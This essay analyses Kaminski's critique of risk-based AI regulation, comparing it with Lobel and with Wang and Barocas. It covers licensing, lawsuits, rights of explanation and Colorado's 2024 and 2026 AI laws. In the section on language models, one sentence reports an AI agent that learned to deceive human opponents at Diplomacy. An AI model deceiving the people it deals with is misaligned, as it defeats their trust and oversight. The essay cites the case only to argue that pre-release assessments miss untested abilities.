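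Accuracy is also hard to establish when the data record what officials did. Suppose 50 people in group A and 50 in group B commit another crime, but the police patrol group A's neighbourhood so heavily that they arrest all 50 there and only 20 in group B. The records would show the same 50 and 20 as in the table, and the tool would appear as accurate as before, but its predictions would partly reflect where the police patrol. The developer couldn't discover this by testing the tool against the same records, and judges who trusted it would go on jailing more people from group A. Kaminski contrasts such predictions with baseball statistics, where the facts are mostly undisputed.

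Techno-correctionism is a somewhat exaggerated description of the new AI laws. Kaminski herself notes that the draft EU Act banned a few uses, and NIST tells organisations in its framework to consider doing without AI. More bans would not fully satisfy Eaglin (2023) either, who denies in *Racializing Algorithms* that tinkering with the tools and abolishing them are the only options, and asks scholars how law could challenge racial hierarchy directly. In the example above, banning the software would not change the patrols.

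*The Law of AI for Good* (Lobel, 2023), published three months before Kaminski's paper, raises a harder objection. Lobel says that lawmakers dwell on AI's harms, neglect its benefits and fail to compare it with the human decisions it would replace. Suppose that judges working without the tool would wrongly detain 15 of group A's 50 non-reoffenders and 8 of group B's 80. The tool, which wrongly detains 10 and 4, would then be an improvement for both groups, and refusing it on principle would jail nine more people who would not reoffend. Kaminski can reply that the comparison depends on records she distrusts, but the judges' errors are at least as hard to measure, and somebody has to decide in the meantime. Lobel's objection is therefore strong for sentencing. It is weaker for the street cameras, because no police force could recognise everyone who walks past. Without the software, officers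 would follow a few suspects and leave most people unobserved.

Lobel and Kaminski discuss several of the same laws, including the draft EU Act, and find opposite faults in them. Lobel objects that the laws are almost entirely about risk, while Kaminski objects that they take the use of AI for granted, and both descriptions are largely accurate.

### What carries over to language models

Kaminski's paper came out about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it deals mainly with systems that make or guide decisions about people. It doesn't discuss large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can write, answer questions and produce computer code. Some of her argument applies to them unchanged. Using a chatbot to rank job applicants, for example, raises the same questions as older hiring software about whether it is fair and whether to use it at all.

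*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas, Selbst and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) explains why the risks of generative AI are harder to measure than those of predictive AI. The developer of a tool that predicts reoffending can keep some old cases out of the training data and check the tool's predictions against what happened, and other people can repeat the check. A language model has learned to predict missing words, but people use it to write children's stories, draft legal documents and repair software. No single set of right answers covers all those uses, and different instructions or some extra training can change how the model behaves. A developer who assesses the model before release can therefore say little about the harm that particular uses will do. Other companies then adapt the model and build products on it, which makes it hard to tell afterwards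 who was responsible for what.

Wang and Barocas recommend that regulators focus on uses and their consequences. They would allow rules based on a model's technical properties only as a last resort, when the danger is severe and plausible, rules on use would be impractical, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. One possible case they discuss is catastrophic risk, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons.

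Kaminski's doubts about impact assessments apply more strongly to language models than to the systems she had in mind, because an assessor can list only the abilities that somebody has thought to test. Kolt gives the example of an AI agent that learned to play the strategy game Diplomacy and unexpectedly also learned to deceive its human opponents. Kaminski's third criticism is harder to apply to language models. A city can refuse to install facial recognition cameras, but a language model has thousands of uses, and banning it would stop the harmless ones too. Regulators would have to ask separately whether AI belongs in each use, or ask much earlier whether a company should build the model, a question Kaminski's paper discusses only in general terms.

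## The tools Kaminski would add, and what lawmakers have since tried

Kaminski offers no single fix and admits that this is probably unsatisfying. She asks lawmakers to acknowledge which problems risk regulation can't solve, and then to consider the tools they have left out. Regulators in other fields have used most of these tools for decades.

### Bans and licences

Kaminski would ban AI products that don't work, at least where they significantly affect people. Her example is hiring software marketed as able to read an applicant's personality or emotions, which the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa has compared to phrenology, the old practice of judging character from the shape of the skull. Impact assessments are poorly suited to such products, because a vendor could adjust the software until men and women got equal scores without making the scores meaningful.

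Lawmakers could get much the same result by requiring vendors to show that they used accepted methods and sound research. A vendor of personality-reading software would probably fail that test and be unable to sell it. This seems better than a list of banned products, which goes out of date and can leave odd gaps. Critics of the draft EU Act complained that it would stop the police from scanning faces live in a public place but might let a private company do it. But an accuracy requirement wouldn't stop facial recognition that works perfectly. Lawmakers would need to ban that or limit how the police may use it.

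Licensing would put the burden of proof on the vendor. Kaminski cites Andrew Tutt's proposal for "an FDA for algorithms", which would approve algorithms before wide release. She also cites a lighter version by Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, under which certain systems would be unlawful until their developers justified them, either to a regulator or through self-certification. Self-certification would have the same weakness as the EU's approach to hiring software, and Kaminski suggests using outside assessors for risks to rights as well as safety.

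A licence can also have conditions. A city could let trained officers use facial recognition to identify a suspect from a photograph, but forbid them to track people with it. Testing before release tends to miss the problems that arise when people use a system for a purpose its designers never tested, or without understanding its limits, and conditions like these deal with those problems. Kaminski mentions judges who rely on reoffending scores without realising how often the scores may be wrong.

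If harm appears later, a regulator could withdraw a revocable licence, but only if someone is monitoring the system after its release. Regulators can do the monitoring themselves or make companies report problems, and Kaminski says that self-reporting would need spot checks. New York's experience supports her, but it also shows that the checkers need to be competent, since the city missed most of the possible violations that state auditors found. Regulators may also hesitate to withdraw a system that hospitals or banks depend on.

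Licensing is slow and expensive, and large companies can afford it more easily than small ones. It also works best for products with a definite use, such as drugs, rather than general-purpose ones such as language models. Kaminski mentions milder options, such as allowing research on a system while restricting its public use. Another is the regulatory sandbox, in which companies test a technology under controlled conditions while the regulator tests rules for it.

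In 2026 the US government moved towards licensing the most capable AI models, but not the hiring and policing tools that concern Kaminski. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework to give federal officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis that October, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", called the result licensing in practice. It resembles a revocable licence because officials can take a model off the market. But to get a licence of the kind Kaminski describes, a developer would need to know what it had to prove. The Information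 reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details of its framework, so outsiders could not judge whether it was applying a consistent standard.

### Worst cases and public standards

To stop companies from counting unknown risks as zero, Kaminski suggests requiring them to identify the best and worst plausible outcomes and weigh the two explicitly, as Farber proposes. Companies could also run stress tests, using invented disasters or data from past bad periods. The retail chain with the ranking software, for example, could test it on applications from 2020, when the pandemic left many capable people with gaps in their work history. If the software ranked most of them near the bottom, the chain would learn of the problem before the next recession.

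A stress test covers only the disasters that somebody has thought of, so Kaminski also recommends borrowing from resilience regulation, in which regulators assume that some harm will occur and try to limit it. For example, the chain might have to keep enough recruiters to read applications by hand if it had to switch the software off.

Performance standards would address the value choices that companies now make in private. The regulator sets the required result, and companies decide how to achieve it. New York could have set a minimum impact ratio of 0.8 and let vendors choose between using better data, switching models and abandoning the tool. Kaminski points out that most AI laws don't set such standards, because their drafters have avoided defining terms such as "fair". Somebody would still have to choose the measure and the minimum, and she wants that done through legislation or public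 rulemaking.

Her example is Washington Senate Bill 5116, on government use of automated decisions. It would have required the state's chief information officer to consult affected groups and then define "systemic discrimination" in formal rules. The bill never became law, so nobody knows whether the consultation would have produced a workable definition.

### The case for lawsuits

None of these tools would compensate anybody. A legislature could set up a compensation fund without involving the courts, and Kaminski mentions a proposal to compensate victims of self-driving cars the way the United States compensates people injured by childhood vaccines. But she wants lawsuits for other reasons too.

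Lawsuits bring out information because a claimant's lawyers can demand internal documents, and lawyers working for a share of the damages have a strong incentive to read them carefully. Kaminski cites Wagner's work on class actions in which such lawyers uncovered facts that regulators had missed, and public outrage then pushed the regulators to act. The email warning Uber's executives about lone operators is the kind of document these lawyers look for. Regulators can also learn from the judgments and write into their rules the precautions that courts decide a careful company should have taken. Kaminski thinks that without this feedback, risk regulation may stagnate or fall under the control of the companies it is supposed to regulate.

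For physical injuries, much of the necessary law already exists. To win a negligence case, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. In a 2024 primer for the research organisation RAND, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, concluded that AI developers who neglect the industry's leading safety practices, such as rigorous testing, may be much more exposed to liability, though it is uncertain how courts would apply the law to large-scale harm. If they are right, even voluntary guidance can have some legal effect, because a claimant can point to careful competitors who followed it.

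That helps less with the harms Kaminski writes about most. She says American tort law doesn't clearly make anyone liable when software treats people unfairly or invades their privacy. Lawmakers could fill this gap with a private right of action, which lets individuals, and not only regulators, sue over a violation.

One objection is that liability aimed specifically at AI would discourage people from using it even where it works better than the alternative. Suppose a hospital's doctors overlook 10 of every 100 patients who need extra care, and new software would overlook only 6. If patients overlooked by the software could sue but those overlooked by doctors could not, the hospital might sensibly keep the old method, and four more patients would go without the extra care. This is a good argument against holding software to a stricter standard than people, but Kaminski doesn't ask for that.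 The argument is weaker against a law that makes the hospital liable for both kinds of mistake.

### Notice, explanation and appeal

People can use some rights without going to court. In October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which called for notice that an automated system was in use, an explanation of its decisions, and "timely human consideration and remedy" for anyone who wanted to contest one. The Council of Europe had recommended similar rights in 2020. The EU's data protection authorities complained that the draft AI Act didn't mention the people affected at all, which they called a "blind spot". The EU later added a right to explanation to the Act.

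Kaminski argues that besides helping the individual, these rights let outsiders check both companies and their regulators, because a company that has to explain its decisions reveals something about how it makes them. She also thinks that a chance to be heard protects people's dignity and makes the system more legitimate, even if the decision stays the same.

The Blueprint was only guidance. Congress never enacted it, and the Trump administration did not adopt it after returning to office in January 2025.

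Some critics think forward-looking policy suits AI better than a framework of rights. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the retail chain and its recruiters reject 950 without reading their applications. If ten appeal and three get interviews, the other 940 gain nothing, and the software goes on ranking people as before. A regulator who made the vendor fix the software would help everybody who applied later. This is a strong objection to relying on rights alone, but Kaminski wants rights alongside regulation of the whole system.

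### What Colorado kept

Kaminski ends her paper by warning about path dependency, the tendency of early choices to limit later ones. She fears "that what we have now is all we are going to get". Colorado has since passed two AI laws that allow a partial test of that fear.

Governor Jared Polis signed the first, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It covered AI used in important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and insurance. The Colorado General Assembly's *SB205* (2024) required companies that used such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and required most of them to run a risk management programme and complete impact assessments. The programme had to be reasonable in light of the NIST framework or an equivalent, which would give legal force to voluntary guidance. The act also gave individuals several rights, so it combined the kind of risk regulation Kaminski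 criticises with some of the protections she thought it lacked.

The Colorado act never took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), Polis and the technology industry had called for changes since the signing. The start date had already moved from February to 30 June 2026 when Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April. The US Justice Department later joined xAI's side. They argued that the act violated developers' freedom of speech by making them build "state-enforced orthodoxy" about diversity into their systems.

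The court has not decided whether they are right. On 27 April, the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) granted a pause that both sides had requested. It bars the attorney general from investigating or penalising violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's coming request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. The pause also covers any replacement law that legislators passed in the same session.

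They passed one within weeks. According to the bill's official page, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), it was introduced on 1 May and passed 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new act, SB 26-189, repeals the first and applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. The main differences for companies that use these systems are as follows.

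| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk management programme | Required | Not required |
| Impact assessment | Yearly, and within 90 days of a major change | Not required |
| Telling people AI is in use | Directly, where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
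| Explaining an unfavourable decision | Main reasons, and how far AI contributed | Description of the decision and AI's role, within 30 days |
| Correcting personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

If the woman the software ranked 300th lived in Colorado, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) would require the retail chain to describe the software's role in her rejection and, if she asked, to tell her the software's name, its developer and the kinds of data it used. She could correct a wrong employment date but not her ranking, because the right to correction excludes scores and predictions. She could also ask to have a trained person, with the power to reverse the decision, review the evidence without simply deferring to the software.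 With hundreds of rejected applicants, the chain might reply that such a review was not commercially reasonable.

She couldn't sue the chain for ignoring these duties, but she could still sue under the state's existing discrimination law, and what she had learned about the software might help. The new act makes that law easier to use against a software company, though it creates no new right to sue. It confirms that both the vendor and the chain may be liable, divides fault between them, and cancels contract terms that would shift the cost of one's own discrimination to the other.

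The act would give much less protection to the patients whom the hospital algorithm passed over, because it exempts most health-care providers operating in Colorado from its main duties, except in their role as employers. These providers only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, with fuller disclosures when software decides who qualifies for financial assistance.

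Colorado's change only partly fits Kaminski's warning. She feared that impact assessments would become entrenched and block anything stronger, but legislators removed them and kept a weaker version of the individual rights. This was probably easier because the first act had never applied to anyone, so few companies would have built their routines around it. The second act is still lighter than the first, so the state has moved further from the broader regulation she wanted.

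Losing the assessments matters most for harms that no individual can see. One rejected applicant can't tell whether the software ranks women lower in general. The 2024 act would have required the chain to check for such a pattern every year and report any discrimination it found to the attorney general within 90 days. The new act requires no such check. Even under the 2024 act, the public would have learned little, because the act exempted assessments given to the attorney general from the state's open records law.

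Enforcement may be modest even after the pause ends. The legislature gave the attorney general's office $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time. Until 2030, the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses needed at least a year after the final rules to prepare. The office had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw complained that this promise wasn't binding. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

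The attorney general must adopt the final rules by 1 January 2027, and xAI then has 28 days to ask for its injunction. Unless the court changes its order, companies that break the new act in its first weeks will face no penalty from the state. Starting in January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many companies it has given time to comply.
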